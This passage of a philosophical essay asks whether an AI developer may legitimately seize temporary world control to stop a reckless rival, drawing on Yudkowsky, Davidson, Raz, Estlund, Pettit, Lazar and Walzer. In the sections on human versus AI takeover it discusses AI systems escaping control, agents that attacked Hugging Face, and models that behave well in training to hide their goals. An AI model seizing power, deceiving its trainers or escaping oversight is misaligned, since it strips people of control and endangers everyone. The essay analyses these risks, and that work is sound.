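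One commenter asked what happens when the number of lives at stake becomes astronomically large. Another replied that it then becomes even more important not to rely on a plan that merely seems likely to work. This is a good answer to anyone who would relax the rule because so many future lives are at stake, since larger stakes don't make a person's judgement more accurate.

Stuart Armstrong, also commenting, doubted that power changes people at all. Doing favours for friends makes a builder a good friend but makes a politician corrupt. If he is right, the developer's directors could rule badly without changing, because the loyalty to colleagues that was a virtue in a start-up would be favouritism in a government.

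Yudkowsky later argued that the first project with a safe and powerful AI must stop all the others, which seems to require what this rule forbids. One of several ways to try to reconcile the two is to say that a pivotal act removes a danger without seizing power, but enforcing a worldwide suspension of AI development takes the powers of a government.

Those who would take control could also rely on Yudkowsky's exemption for machines. He thinks a well-designed AI would lack the human tendency to be corrupted by power, so it could follow its own moral estimates where a person should not. One commenter replied that corrupted humans would be writing its code. The exemption also doesn't fit an AI that carries out a task chosen by its makers, because the makers are still relying on their own judgement.

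Yudkowsky's consistency is easier to defend than that of a developer who borrows his argument. Corrupted hardware can be expected to make people overrate plans that put them in charge, but he concluded that no project was fit to act. A company that accepts his account of the danger and claims to be ready to act has reached the kind of conclusion he warned about in 2008.

Yudkowsky's current position is closer to the 2008 rule. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he argues that only a worldwide treaty restricting AI hardware can remove the danger, and that unlawful violence would fail because stopping one company or data centre leaves the others running. That explains why the acts available today would be pointless, but not what a company should do if it had an act that would work. The five-year developer claims to be in that position, so the conflict with the 2008 rule remains in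 its case.

A rule without exceptions also gives rivals less reason to race out of fear, if they believe the company follows it. Critch describes this danger in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. A company that made an exception for emergencies would frighten rivals almost as much as one with no rule.

### Who would actually seize power

Even if few people are malevolent, they could make up a substantial share of those who seize power. Suppose one person in a hundred is malevolent, and malevolent people are ten times as likely as others to seize power if they get the chance. About 9% of the people who seize power would then be malevolent. If they are twenty times as likely, the figure is 17%.

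Only a few people may ever have the chance to take control of transformative AI. In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, Kastner (2025) explores how the head of an AI company could become one of them. Members of his team at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate a 2% to 20% probability that a CEO uses AI to become dictator of the world, if AI systems do not themselves take over. The probability is higher when seizures of power by a small group are included.

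The estimates assume that AI itself does not take over, so someone who thinks there is a 40% chance of AI takeover should multiply the range of 2% to 20% by 0.6, giving 1.2% to 12%. The estimates are guesses that differ by a factor of ten, so they are too rough for precise calculations. But even 2% is a lot for an event of this kind, and in the worlds the estimate covers, the character of whoever controls the AI matters most.

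*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) questions the common assumption that any human ruler would be better than an AI that had escaped control. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for being selfish when they could get away with it, whereas developers try to reward their models only for good behaviour and can watch them more closely than any society watches its members. Davidson therefore expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average person does.

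Davidson compares an AI that would seize power with a human who would, because the average AI and the average person wouldn't. If an AI has seized power, its training has clearly failed in some way, perhaps completely. But he thinks the failure might be partial, because developers could give an AI decent goals but fail to make it accept human control. A human who seizes power is more likely than most people to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). They might also be sadistic or vengeful, which seems less likely in an AI.

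Davidson also expects that an AI capable of taking over would avoid many of the disastrous mistakes a human might make, though a human who listened to AI advice could avoid them too. In what he describes as a rough research note, he leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover.

Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* objected to its argument. One, evhub, thought it correct if alignment is easy but wrong if alignment is hard, because difficult alignment makes AI takeover more likely and also makes the values of the AI that takes over worse. Another pointed out that a capable AI would behave well during training whatever its goals, because good behaviour earns reward, so its kindness would be little evidence of what those goals are.

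The objection about extinction is more serious. One commenter argued that hardly any competent person wants everyone dead, whereas an AI with badly wrong goals could kill everyone as a side effect. Someone replied that past conquerors needed other people's help, so we can learn little from their behaviour about a ruler who could replace everyone with machines. They added that Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity without that constraint. The first commenter answered that most human desires beyond physical needs involve other people, even if only as an audience, and that a terrible regime can still change if it leaves survivors.

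That last point seems right, and it makes extinction worse than most tyrannies. But it holds only if the tyranny eventually ends, and an AI-assisted ruler might be able to make it permanent.

Davidson wrote in early 2025 that current models were "really nice", but warned that more training on automated tasks could give later models less attractive drives. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 behaved more like the models he warned about. This makes his general comparison harder to accept, at least for an AI as badly misaligned as the one Yudkowsky fears. His point about human selection does not depend on that comparison, because the directors may be better than a rogue AI and still be much worse than the people they would rule.

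### Whether secure power improves its holder

In August 2026, Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, and a LessWrong contributor who writes as cousin_it published a debate about what a ruler in control of transformative AI would do. They had spent about a month exchanging private drafts, revising them in response to each other over some ten rounds. Both would prefer not to build superintelligence for now, or to build one that acts on human morality without obeying any particular person. They disagree about whether one person or many should control a superintelligence that simply follows orders.

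Herd thinks that "secure power probably purifies", meaning that a ruler with nothing to fear would gradually develop more coherent values, which is good if the ruler was fairly decent to begin with. His standard for decency is low, since it only requires wishing others well more than wishing them ill, and he thinks the vast majority of people meet it.

He explains the cruelty of past rulers mainly by their circumstances. They feared being overthrown and perhaps tortured along with their families, they needed to extract wealth from their subjects, and their advisers lied to them. In the Soviet Union, for example, a regional party chief promised to triple meat production and met his target by slaughtering so many animals that later production collapsed. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have honest information, would not need anyone's labour, and could make everyone rich at almost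 no cost.

Herd also expects the ruler to keep changing for decades or centuries, while talking to other people and to an AI that says what it thinks unless told to flatter. He believes most people would eventually reach something like libertarian utilitarianism, leaving others free and well off while keeping plenty for their own projects. He gives a 90% to 99% chance that one person's rule would turn out good or very good in the long run. He puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1% to 10% for the people most likely to gain control, and stresses his uncertainty.

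Herd's other argument is that spreading such power would be worse. A gun gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, but an advanced AI could design new weapons or a still more advanced AI. If many people had such an AI, the world would need a defence against every weapon any of them might invent, and the most vicious person could gain by striking first. Preventing this might require constant surveillance of everyone, which would concentrate power again. He would prefer a small cooperative group to a single ruler, and would like it even better if the group answered to the public.

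Cousin_it replies that rulers have usually treated people worse when those people had less power over them. King Leopold II was good to the Belgians while being horrific to the Congolese, so his temperament cannot explain the difference. Herd answers that Leopold wanted rubber, which a ruler with superintelligence would not need to extract by force. Cousin_it anticipates this answer by pointing out that the early United States did not need Native Americans' labour and pushed them aside anyway. Herd attributes that to the desire for land.

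Herd has still not shown that a greedy ruler would eventually have enough, and greed stops being a danger only if that happens. A ruler who wants the whole galaxy could see everyone else as being in the way, much as settlers saw the people who already lived on the land they wanted.

Cousin_it also worries about rulers who mean well. One might impose a religion, try to create a new kind of citizen, or put gay people through conversion therapy. Herd hopes an honest AI would talk the ruler out of such things, but cousin_it expects rulers to choose an AI that agrees with them, as they have always preferred yes-men. An AI like that could also lead a ruler to see other people as less and less real.

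cousin_it argues that if power is spread widely, defences will improve along with weapons. Someone may design a virus in a basement, but someone else's AI may design the cure, and the authorities would have better AI than either. Herd thinks defence is unlikely to win in every field, and a single loss would be enough for disaster. His argument is stronger on this point, but it supports restricting the most dangerous systems more clearly than it supports giving them to one person. Several governments could share control of those systems without giving every household its own.

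Other commenters doubted that comfort improves anyone. One of them compared the ruler to a three-year-old who gets everything they ask for and never faces a difficulty unless they request it. People often change because something in their lives feels wrong, and superintelligence could provide endless distractions from that feeling. The ruler might also ask for some strange change to their own mind before asking to become wiser, and the change might leave them never wanting to ask.

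Another commenter observed that many people today are physically safe but still anxious about what others think of them. A ruler in that position might try to control culture to stay admired. Herd accepts that social fears would remain, but thinks that producing good results is the easiest way to earn approval. He concedes that an AI could also make everyone think highly of the ruler, but says this need not be very harmful in itself. This is worrying because such a ruler would not hear the criticism that Herd relies on to improve him.

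An estimate as low as his 1% to 10% is also hard to justify. Elsewhere in the discussion he guesses that fewer than 1% of people are plainly sadistic, and he agrees that they are overrepresented among the powerful. If 1% of people are sadists and they are ten times as likely as others to gain control, about 9% of rulers would be sadists. His estimate is therefore reasonable only if selection for sadists is fairly weak or sadists are much rarer than 1%.

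Even a small chance of a horrible outcome can matter a great deal, because that outcome might be worse than extinction. If extinction is worth 0, a horrible outcome is worth −1, and the other possible futures under the ruler average 0.5, then a 10% chance of the horrible outcome lowers the expected value of the future under the ruler from 0.5 to 0.35.

Herd's argument does little to support the five-year developer. He expects people to improve once their power is secure, and says that fear and competition make them worse. But the directors would spend their five years fending off governments and rivals, and might face prosecution when they stepped down. If he is right about secure power, cancelling the handover would make the directors more trustworthy, so his argument is a poor defence of temporary control.

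### Experiments on power and selfishness

Herd says that the psychological literature supports his view indirectly. Experiments can show how people treat strangers who cannot retaliate, though not what centuries of absolute power would do to anyone.

In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much of it to give to an anonymous stranger, who has to accept the decision. *Dictator Games: A Meta Study* (Christoph Engel, 2011) pooled the results of more than a hundred papers. Players gave away 28% of the money on average. Although 36% of players gave nothing, the results fit Herd's claim that most people care at least a little about strangers.

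People give less in the dictator game when they can also take. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, John List (2007) let some players take money from the stranger as well as give it. About 70% gave something in the ordinary game, compared with about 35% when they could take a dollar and about 10% when they could take five. Nicholas Bardsley's *Dictator Game Giving: Altruism or Artefact?* (2008) independently found that a chance to take reduced giving. A world ruler would have far more ways to take than any player in these games, so the ordinary game probably makes people look too generous.

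In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues directly varied how much power leaders had. Leaders decided how much they and their followers would earn, and could enrich themselves by choosing options that reduced the group's total. In a first study with 478 participants, leaders behaved more selfishly when they had more followers and when they had more options. A second study, with 240 participants, followed leaders over repeated decisions. Honest people started out less selfish, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

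These leaders had no rivals and no reason to fear a revolt, so insecurity cannot explain what they did. That counts against Herd's view that competition is the main thing that corrupts rulers. He could fairly answer that these leaders still had money to gain, whereas the ruler he describes would already have everything money can buy.

A different experiment is more favourable to him. DeCelles and colleagues (2012), in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?*, asked students how important it was to them to be fair and caring. Some then wrote about a time they had power over someone, and others about an ordinary day. Afterwards, each student could take up to ten points from a shared pot. Taking more points improved a student's chance of winning $100, but there would be no prize if the group took too much.

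Students who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, however much they had said they cared about being moral. Among those who wrote about having power, the students who cared less took about 7.5 points and those who cared more took about 5.5. This evidence suggests that power strengthens whatever character a person already has, which is close to Herd's view and makes selection even more important. But these students were only remembering power. The leaders in Bendahan's studies made decisions that affected real earnings, and honesty did not protect them in the same way.

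Findings from writing exercises of this kind have also replicated poorly. Galinsky and colleagues (2006), in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, asked 57 students to write about either having power or being under someone else's power, and then to draw the letter E on their own foreheads. Of those who had written about having power, 33% drew the E backwards for anyone facing them, compared with 12% of the others. This seemed to show that power makes people forget other points of view. Ebersole and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated one of that paper's tests of this idea with about 3,000 participants and found no clear effect.

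The most famous study of power, the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, is even less useful. Students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners, but *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (Thibault Le Texier, 2019) showed from the archives that the organisers had told the guards how to behave.

Studies of wealth give mixed evidence on Herd's claim that material security makes people kinder. *Higher Social Class Predicts Increased Unethical Behavior* (Piff et al., 2012) found that drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut off other drivers and pedestrians. *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class on Prosocial Behavior* (Korndörfer et al., 2015) used much larger surveys and mostly found the opposite, with richer and better educated people more likely to donate and volunteer. *Giving Behavior of Millionaires* (Smeets et al., 2015) found that Dutch millionaires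 gave more to poor recipients who could not refuse the offer than to those who could.

So wealth does not reliably make people selfish, which is a point in Herd's favour. However, none of these rich people could silence their critics or rewrite the law, and giving away a hundred euros is a weak test of a millionaire's generosity.

The experimenters also usually assigned power at random. That is the right way to measure what power does to people, but it doesn't capture how people who seek power differ from those who don't. Anyone who seizes control of transformative AI will have wanted it, so the participants in these studies were probably better than the rulers they stand in for.

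## Whether good results give a right to rule

Suppose the five-year developer's directors are as decent and capable as they believe, and that the world will go well if they control transformative AI. They may still have no right to control it. Philosophers disagree about what could give anyone such a right, and about how far good results contribute to it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates three things that "a right to rule" can mean. The weakest is moral permission to give orders and enforce them, even if nobody has a duty to obey. A stronger one is the power to create duties, so that you ought to keep to a speed limit because the government set it. In the fullest sense, subjects also owe their obedience to the ruler. For the developer to switch off a rival's computers, moral permission is enough. But the rival's engineers would do wrong by quietly rebuilding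 them only if the developer also had the power to create duties.

### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority is the most helpful one for a ruler whose case rests on results. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how anyone could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the "normal justification thesis", is roughly that you have authority over me if I would act better on the reasons I already have by following your orders than by deciding for myself.

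Taxes are an easy example. People already have reason to pay a fair share towards common needs, but left alone they would disagree about how much that is. A competent tax office settles the amount, and people who pay it act on those reasons better than they would by guessing, but only if they let the office's figure replace their own calculations. Raz calls this the service conception of authority, because the ruler serves its subjects by helping them do what they ought to do anyway.

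A ruler with a superintelligent adviser might seem to pass this test better than any government in history. Raz's thesis normally limits a ruler's authority, because the ruler has to pass the test separately for each person and each topic. A drug agency may have authority over most patients but not over a pharmacologist who understands a drug better than the agency does. But a superintelligence would understand the drug better than the pharmacologist too, and it might also know more than anyone about diet, investment and foreign policy, in which case the limit would almost disappear.

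However, the directors would be relying on the AI's knowledge rather than their own. They would add nothing by passing on its advice unchanged, and would probably make it worse by altering it. They could publish the advice and let people follow it. Their orders would add something only where everyone has to follow a single decision, such as which data centres may run. Raz thinks securing this kind of coordination is a major source of political authority, but an elected body with the same AI could do it equally well.

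Raz also recognises matters in which deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly. Government psychologists might choose better friends for you than you would, but you should still choose your own. Self-government may be at least partly a matter of this kind.

Raz's theory also requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about an authority's legitimacy, and Placani criticises the theory over this condition in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. The condition is especially hard for a superintelligence to meet, because its subjects could not follow its reasoning and most of the evidence that its rule was good for them would come from the AI or its owners. A long public record of correct predictions would help, but a new ruler would not have one.

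Two counterexamples suggest that Raz's thesis leaves something out. The philosopher Stephen Darwall imagines a financial adviser whose instructions would make a client richer. A client who ignores them may be foolish, but the adviser has no standing to demand obedience. Thomas Christiano, adapting a case from Bernard Williams, imagines George, an opponent of the Nazis who agrees to run their chemical weapons factory because he would run it worse than anyone else they could appoint. By following their orders, George slows weapons production and so acts better on his own reasons than he otherwise would, which seems to imply, on Raz's thesis, that the Nazis have authority over him.

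Raz can reply that he is explaining how orders create duties, not who may demand obedience. Nathan Adams would add that a ruler must be trustworthy and must accept the responsibility that comes with the power to change what others ought to do. That repair seems sensible, but it means good results are no longer enough. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* likewise argues that Raz's thesis does not capture when a democracy has legitimate authority.

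Raz's theory supports some of the authority the five-year developer wants, but not all of it. Engineers at a reckless competitor already have overwhelming reason not to kill everyone. If the developer's directors understand the danger better than the engineers do, and the engineers can know this, an order to stop would help the engineers act on that reason. No similar argument gives the directors authority over how the world divides its new wealth.

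### Expertise without authority

*Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) summarises a common argument for rule by the knowledgeable: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know should rule. The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others, but denies that they should therefore rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), he replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy.

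A doctor's right to treat you comes mainly from your consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs another basis, and Estlund thinks expertise cannot provide it. If knowledge gave authority and one religion were true, its followers should rule everyone else, including people who reasonably doubt it. Estlund therefore requires that a justification for power be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. He excludes crazy and vicious views, such as a Nazi's, but an atheist's objection to Catholic rule counts even if Catholicism is true.

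Estlund thinks some bosses are legitimate, and in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) he wrote that his question sometimes has a satisfactory answer. His answer for democracy compares elections with jury trials. A jailer should not free a prisoner whom he privately thinks innocent, because a proper trial tends to reach the truth and its verdict has moral force even when the jury is wrong. A coin toss would be as fair as an election, but nobody would accept it, since we also expect voters to do better than chance. Estlund allows that some expert might do better still, but he defends democracy as the most accurate of the procedures that people can generally accept.

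Superintelligence somewhat weakens this argument. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund considered giving economists or college graduates extra votes, and objected that reasonable citizens could doubt the benefits of the extra education. If an AI correctly predicted the effects of every new law for twenty years, reasonable citizens would find it hard to doubt its expertise, at least on questions of fact. But no record of predictions can show how much liberty to give up for safety, or whether the developer's directors are the right people to set the AI's goals.

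The philosopher Jason Brennan has tried to avoid the fallacy. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes him agreeing that a nutritionist may not force anyone to follow a diet, however good it would be for them. He relies instead on the principle, roughly, that incompetent people should not have power over others. The developer could apply this principle to a reckless competitor, since gambling with everyone's lives is exercising power over them without any right to it. But this would not show that the directors should have that power, and the same principle would disqualify them if they were incompetent.

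Estlund himself offers the developer a better argument. Philosophers who base authority on consent agree that a threat can make consent void, but they treat a refusal as always valid, which Estlund questions. After a plane crash, a flight attendant might order an uninjured passenger to help with the wounded. The passenger cannot escape the duty by refusing the attendant's authority, because the refusal would be wrong. A reckless company's refusal to stop might be void in the same way. However, the attendant's authority covers only the rescue and ends when help arrives.

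### The kind master

People who benefit from a ruler may still have reason to object to being under the ruler's power. Isaiah Berlin compared freedom to having open doors, including doors you don't want to go through. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) adds a doorkeeper who could shut any of them at will. Even if he never shuts one, you can go through only because he lets you.

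Philip Pettit takes this idea from the Roman republicans, who thought that a slave was unfree however much latitude the master allowed (Pettit 2026, *Domination and Subordination*). He calls this condition domination, meaning that someone else can interfere with your choices more or less as they like. His modern examples include a wife whose husband has legal powers that she lacks, and a worker whose employer can fire her at will. The husband may be indulgent and may even wish he didn't have the power, but his wife still depends on his goodwill.

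The five-year developer would put the whole world in a similar position. If it promised to leave hospitals' AI systems alone, hospitals could keep using them only as long as the directors allowed it. Pettit suggests that free people can look each other in the eye without reason for fear or deference. A health minister who had to ask the directors for an exemption could hardly face them that way.

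I think people under a kind master would still lack self-government even if a superintelligence could guarantee his kindness forever. A critic might answer that our real fear about such a master is that he will become cruel, so the guarantee would perhaps leave us nothing to complain about. But if the master can switch the guarantee off, everyone still depends on his will. A guarantee that nobody can switch off would take away much of his power, which I think is an improvement on slavery, but everyone would then live under rules that he or his engineers wrote and that nobody can change. Pettit would object too, because he thinks people escape domination by their state only if they share control over it and can amend the framework through which they exercise that control.

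Philip Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test" for laws that people dislike. The losing side should be able to regard a decision as bad luck under a system that gave them an equal share of control, without having to suspect that anyone was hostile or indifferent to them. A company that the developer had forbidden to train a new model could not see the decision that way, because its competitor would have made it.

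Niko Kolodny has challenged the weight Pettit gives to freedom from domination, and argued elsewhere that democracy matters because it prevents some people from being subordinate to others. The dispute makes little practical difference in the developer's case, because its directors would both control everyone else and rank above them.

Pettit distinguishes the temporary power of a mugger from power that rests on lasting inequality. So five years of control that really ended would be less serious than permanent control. This is a weak defence, though, because a mugger's power over a victim is still wrong.

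### Ends, procedures and people

In *Automatic Authorities*, Seth Lazar (2024), a philosopher who studies AI and power, measures power over others by how strongly it can affect them, how much of their lives it covers, and how many people are under it. The developer's power might at first cover only AI research, but everyone in the world would be under it.

Lazar thinks power over others always faces objections based on individual freedom, social equality and collective self-determination, even when its holder uses it for noble ends. He therefore thinks anyone with power must pursue justified ends ("what"), follow proper procedures ("how") and have the authority to decide ("who"). Proper procedures include treating like cases alike, explaining decisions, hearing challenges and removing officials who persistently abuse their position.

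Lazar's example is the contact-tracing apps that health authorities wanted during the COVID-19 pandemic. To work well on most phones, an app had to use a system designed by Apple and Google, and the two companies chose a design that protected privacy but could not support manual contact tracing. Lazar leaves open whether they balanced privacy and health correctly, but he objects that they made a decision that belonged to the public health authorities of democracies.

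Good results cannot make up for bad procedures, because a bad procedure can wrong people even when the result is right. A judge who convicts a guilty defendant without a trial reaches the right result but denies the defendant a hearing. Similarly, a laboratory that the directors close by mistake needs somewhere to appeal, even if most of their decisions are good. The developer would also fail the standard about who decides, since the people its board would govern have not given it authority over them.

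Lazar allows that enough good might override these objections without resolving them. If you break a promise to a friend to take an injured stranger to hospital, you have done the right thing, but you still owe your friend an explanation. The developer could accept that it lacks authority and claim only that the emergency overrides that objection.

### The emergency defence

Anyone may pull a stranger out of the way of a car without asking permission. The usual right to defend other people also allows force against whoever endangers them, if the danger is imminent and the force is necessary and proportionate. The defender doesn't have to be elected or get the victims' consent in advance.

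The five-year developer fits much of this description. It believes that everyone is in danger, that the danger is months away, and that it can end it without hurting anyone. Stopping a company's research is plainly proportionate if the alternative is human extinction. Necessity is harder to establish, because the directors must first see whether warnings, evidence or government action would be enough. The competitor may be stopped even if it means no harm, just as people may stop a reckless driver.

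Some defenders instead say that the directors would be doing wrong but ought to do it anyway. Philosophers call this the problem of dirty hands, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* traces to Machiavelli. Michael Walzer's *Political Action* (1973) describes a newly elected leader who opposes torture but learns that a captured rebel probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings. The leader orders the man tortured to save the residents. Walzer thinks that such an act can be right in utilitarian terms and still leave the leader guilty of a moral crime, and that we can tell the leader is a good person only if he admits his guilt and bears it.

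Walzer's argument gives the developer a possible excuse for breaking the rules but no authority to make new ones. It also fits a company badly, because Walzer's leader holds an office that makes him responsible for the city. Walzer is much less sure that the rest of us must be willing to get our hands dirty. Voters can also remove the leader. The developer's directors could promise to accept punishment, but as long as they controlled the most powerful AI in the world, nobody could punish them without their cooperation.

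In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer considers a more extreme case, which he calls a "supreme emergency", Winston Churchill's phrase. He argues that a country may break even the rule against deliberately killing civilians if it faces a danger that is both imminent and exceptionally horrifying, such as a Nazi victory. He thought this might excuse Britain's bombing of German cities early in the war, when it had almost no other way to fight back. He did not think it excused the later raids, which caused most of the deaths and took place after the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war.

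Extinction is at least as terrible as a Nazi victory, so the developer could meet the condition that the threat be horrific. Its act, as described, hurts nobody, so the developer may not need this argument. But Walzer's example is still useful because Britain lost its excuse for the bombing years before the war ended and kept bombing anyway. Commanders had built a large bomber force and kept finding targets for it.

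### Stopping the danger and ruling afterwards

An emergency can therefore justify stopping a danger without justifying rule afterwards. The five-year developer's plan combines the two. If the directors are right about the competitor and have no gentler option, they may halt its project. But they also intend to halt every other AI project in the world, and the right to defend others does not yet cover the many projects that are years away from anything dangerous.

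The directors may reply, as Yudkowsky would, that several of the others will be just as dangerous within two years. That is a reason to be ready to stop them, but two years is also enough time to show governments the evidence and let them act. Someone who takes a gun from an attacker may hold it until the police arrive, but that does not give them the right to police the town, even if they would be good at it.

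The comparison fails if there are no police. Functionalist theories hold that a state may rule without its subjects' consent if its rule is necessary for some morally urgent purpose, such as rescuing people from violence and disorder. Otherwise a few unreasonable people could block a just government by refusing consent. The directors could say that safety from AI is such a purpose and that no existing institution can secure it.

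A. John Simmons gives the counterexample of a state that annexes another's territory by force and then governs it justly. Most people think the annexation is still wrong, even though the new rulers do everything a functionalist could ask. Functionalists reply that we are thinking of real annexations, which usually bring injustice and violence. That may explain some of the intuition, but probably not all of it. Anna Stilz thinks the annexed people lack institutions that reflect their own judgements and priorities. She makes an exception for people who reject the basic requirements of justice, so a company that insisted on its right to endanger everyone could not make this complaint, but the residents of Lagos or Lima, who never claimed such a right, still could.

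The claim of necessity also weakens once the immediate danger is over. The developer's rule is necessary only while nobody else can do the same job, and the developer largely decides how long that lasts, because it controls the system that another body would need. A person who has taken away an attacker's gun is not entitled to keep it for five years by not calling the police. So the directors would have to start looking for a legitimate successor on the first day, and accept one before the five years were up if it was ready. Instead, they have named no recipient and fixed a long term in advance, which gives them more time in power than the emergency justifies.

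If governments could not agree on a successor, the directors might be right to keep the system out of everyone's hands for a while. But keeping it safe would not entitle them to use it for other good purposes. They could legitimately block another dangerous training run, but not settle a border dispute or redesign the world's tax system, even if they would do both well. This limit would be harder to maintain because they would have to rule on exemptions and borderline cases, which I think is a reason to keep the period short.

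People might come to accept the developer's rule, and their acceptance might give it authority. John Locke argued that people tacitly consent to a government by living under it. David Hume replied that a man whom others carried onto a ship does not consent to the captain's authority by staying, since he can leave only by jumping into the sea. Most people cannot easily leave their country either, and if the developer controlled the whole world, they would have nowhere else to go.

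In Lea Brilmayer's example, if the chairman of a board proposes a date for the next meeting and nobody objects, the board has agreed to it. If a window washer swings in and makes the same proposal, the board's silence isn't agreement, because he had no authority to put the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that consent, even tacit consent, might still create authority where none existed, if someone made a clear proposal and invited people to object without fear. The directors could try this, but they would have to let people refuse, and give up their power if people did.

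### Whether legitimacy matters only for its effects

A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, can reject much of this. On this view, consent and fair procedures are valuable because they prevent civil wars, expose mistakes and restrain tyrants. If a seizure still produces the best outcome after we count all those effects, the consequentialist has no further reason to object to it. In Walzer's example, utilitarians would say that the leader who ordered the torture made a hard decision correctly and perhaps deserves to be honoured for it.

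This reply is strong when the alternative is extinction, because a lack of authorisation seems a poor reason to let eight billion people die. But the emergency defence already permits the rescue, so consequentialism matters mainly for what happens afterwards. It could justify permanent rule by the directors if they would run the world even slightly better than anyone else.

Consequentialists may oppose such rule for their own reasons. *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* defends a prohibition on seizing power solely by appeal to the prohibition's results. One argument against dictatorship in *How to make the future better* is that it would probably lead to poor moral views and lost gains from moral trade. In *Longtermist political philosophy*, Barrett and Schmidt ask whether concern for the very long-term future conflicts with values such as legitimacy and democracy, and find the conflicts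 less obvious than they first seem.

The disagreement is clearest when illegitimacy has no bad effects. Suppose two equally happy countries have the same laws. In one, voters choose the laws. In the other, a hidden ruler fakes the election results but happens to want what the voters want. A consequentialist who cares only about wellbeing must say that neither country is better. Most people would think that the ruler wronged the voters, even if they never found out. I find that hard to deny, though we can't judge from this case how bad the wrong is compared with a million deaths.

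A consequentialist could also count how a future comes about as part of how good it is. On one such view, a future that began with a dictator's seizure of power could not be among the best, however happy its inhabitants were. This would lower the value of success in the expected-value comparison. In the earlier example, acting had a slightly higher expected value than refraining, 0.36 to 0.35. If the value of a future under the actor were 0.45 instead of 0.5, the expected value of acting would fall to about 0.33, and refraining would be the better choice. The view matters much less if refraining would almost certainly lead to extinction, because even a future that could not be among the best can be far better than extinction.

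If a seizure of power permanently rules out the best futures, an actor cannot seize power and then put the world on track for them, because nobody can later change how it took power. This is a problem for anyone who wants to take control to keep humanity's options open. MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) uses "viatopia" to mean a stage at which society may not yet know what the best future looks like but is well placed to reach one almost as good. It lists keeping a wide variety of futures possible as one likely feature. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that proposals like viatopia sound liberal in the abstract but risk becoming illiberal in practice, and that we should adapt existing liberal institutions instead.

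This view may be too strict. Almost every modern country owes its borders to conquest, and few people think that England can never be an excellent place to live because William of Normandy seized it in 1066. If one old injustice were enough to rule out the best futures, humanity would have lost them long ago. A more plausible version is that the injustice matters less as later generations gain the power to change what the conqueror built. The English limited their kings' power over centuries, and even executed one king, but people living under a ruler with a loyal superintelligence might never be able to limit that ruler's power.

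## What revolutionary thinkers argued about ends and means

Revolutionaries usually claim to take power on behalf of the people they will rule, whereas William of Normandy claimed the English crown as his inheritance. Revolutionaries also usually promise that the force they use will end a worse wrong. The five-year developer's directors would say much the same. Political thinkers have argued about such claims for more than three centuries, and some in Russia kept arguing after they had taken power.

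### When revolution is permitted

John Locke gave the classic defence of revolution in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Revolution* explains that, for Locke, people set up a government as a trustee to protect their natural rights. If the government violates those rights, it breaks the trust, and the authority to protect them returns to the people, who may use force.

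Even if governments break this trust when they let a reckless company endanger everyone, as the developer could argue, Locke returns the authority to the people as a whole and gives no special share of it to whoever notices the breach first. He also assumed that revolutions would happen only after the people had suffered greatly. The philosopher Allen Buchanan objects, in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that this assumption let Locke avoid the hard question of what a committed few may do to get everyone else to join them. The developer faces a similar question, because the danger it fears has not hurt anyone yet.

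Immanuel Kant thought that revolution was never justified, however badly a government abused its power. He argued that rights are claims about how other people must behave, so a person who enforces their own rights imposes their own reading of the situation on everyone else. Only a public authority that is not a party to the dispute can enforce rights while respecting everyone's freedom equally. A revolutionary destroys that authority and leaves only the wills of private individuals.

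The directors might answer that no world authority over AI exists, so they would not be destroying one. Kant held that people who live without a state may force one another to form one. But in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he refused to extend this to states, because each already has a lawful constitution. A company that imposed its rules on every country would override all those constitutions with its private will.

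Kant's prohibition seems too strict, since it would protect a government that was murdering its own population. Most philosophers now ask which revolutions meet the conditions that just war theory sets for wars between states. The usual conditions are a just cause, last resort, proportionality, a reasonable prospect of success and proper authority. Buchanan (2013), in *The Ethics of Revolution and Its Implications for the Ethics of Intervention*, observed that just war theory had not yet explicitly dealt with revolutions, and he has done much to adapt it to them.

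The clearest just cause for revolution is overthrowing what Buchanan calls a "Resolute Severe Tyranny", a wholly undemocratic regime that persistently violates the basic rights of much of its population and will not reform. Preventing human extinction is surely as good a cause. Bringing abundance sooner is not as good a cause, because making people rich more slowly does not in itself wrong them.

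An action is a last resort only if no less harmful method would work. People without a vote may still be able to strike or refuse to obey. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), compared campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that 53% of the mainly nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. People may be more willing to use violence against some kinds of regime than others, which could explain part of the difference. The developer's directors could also lobby or go to court.

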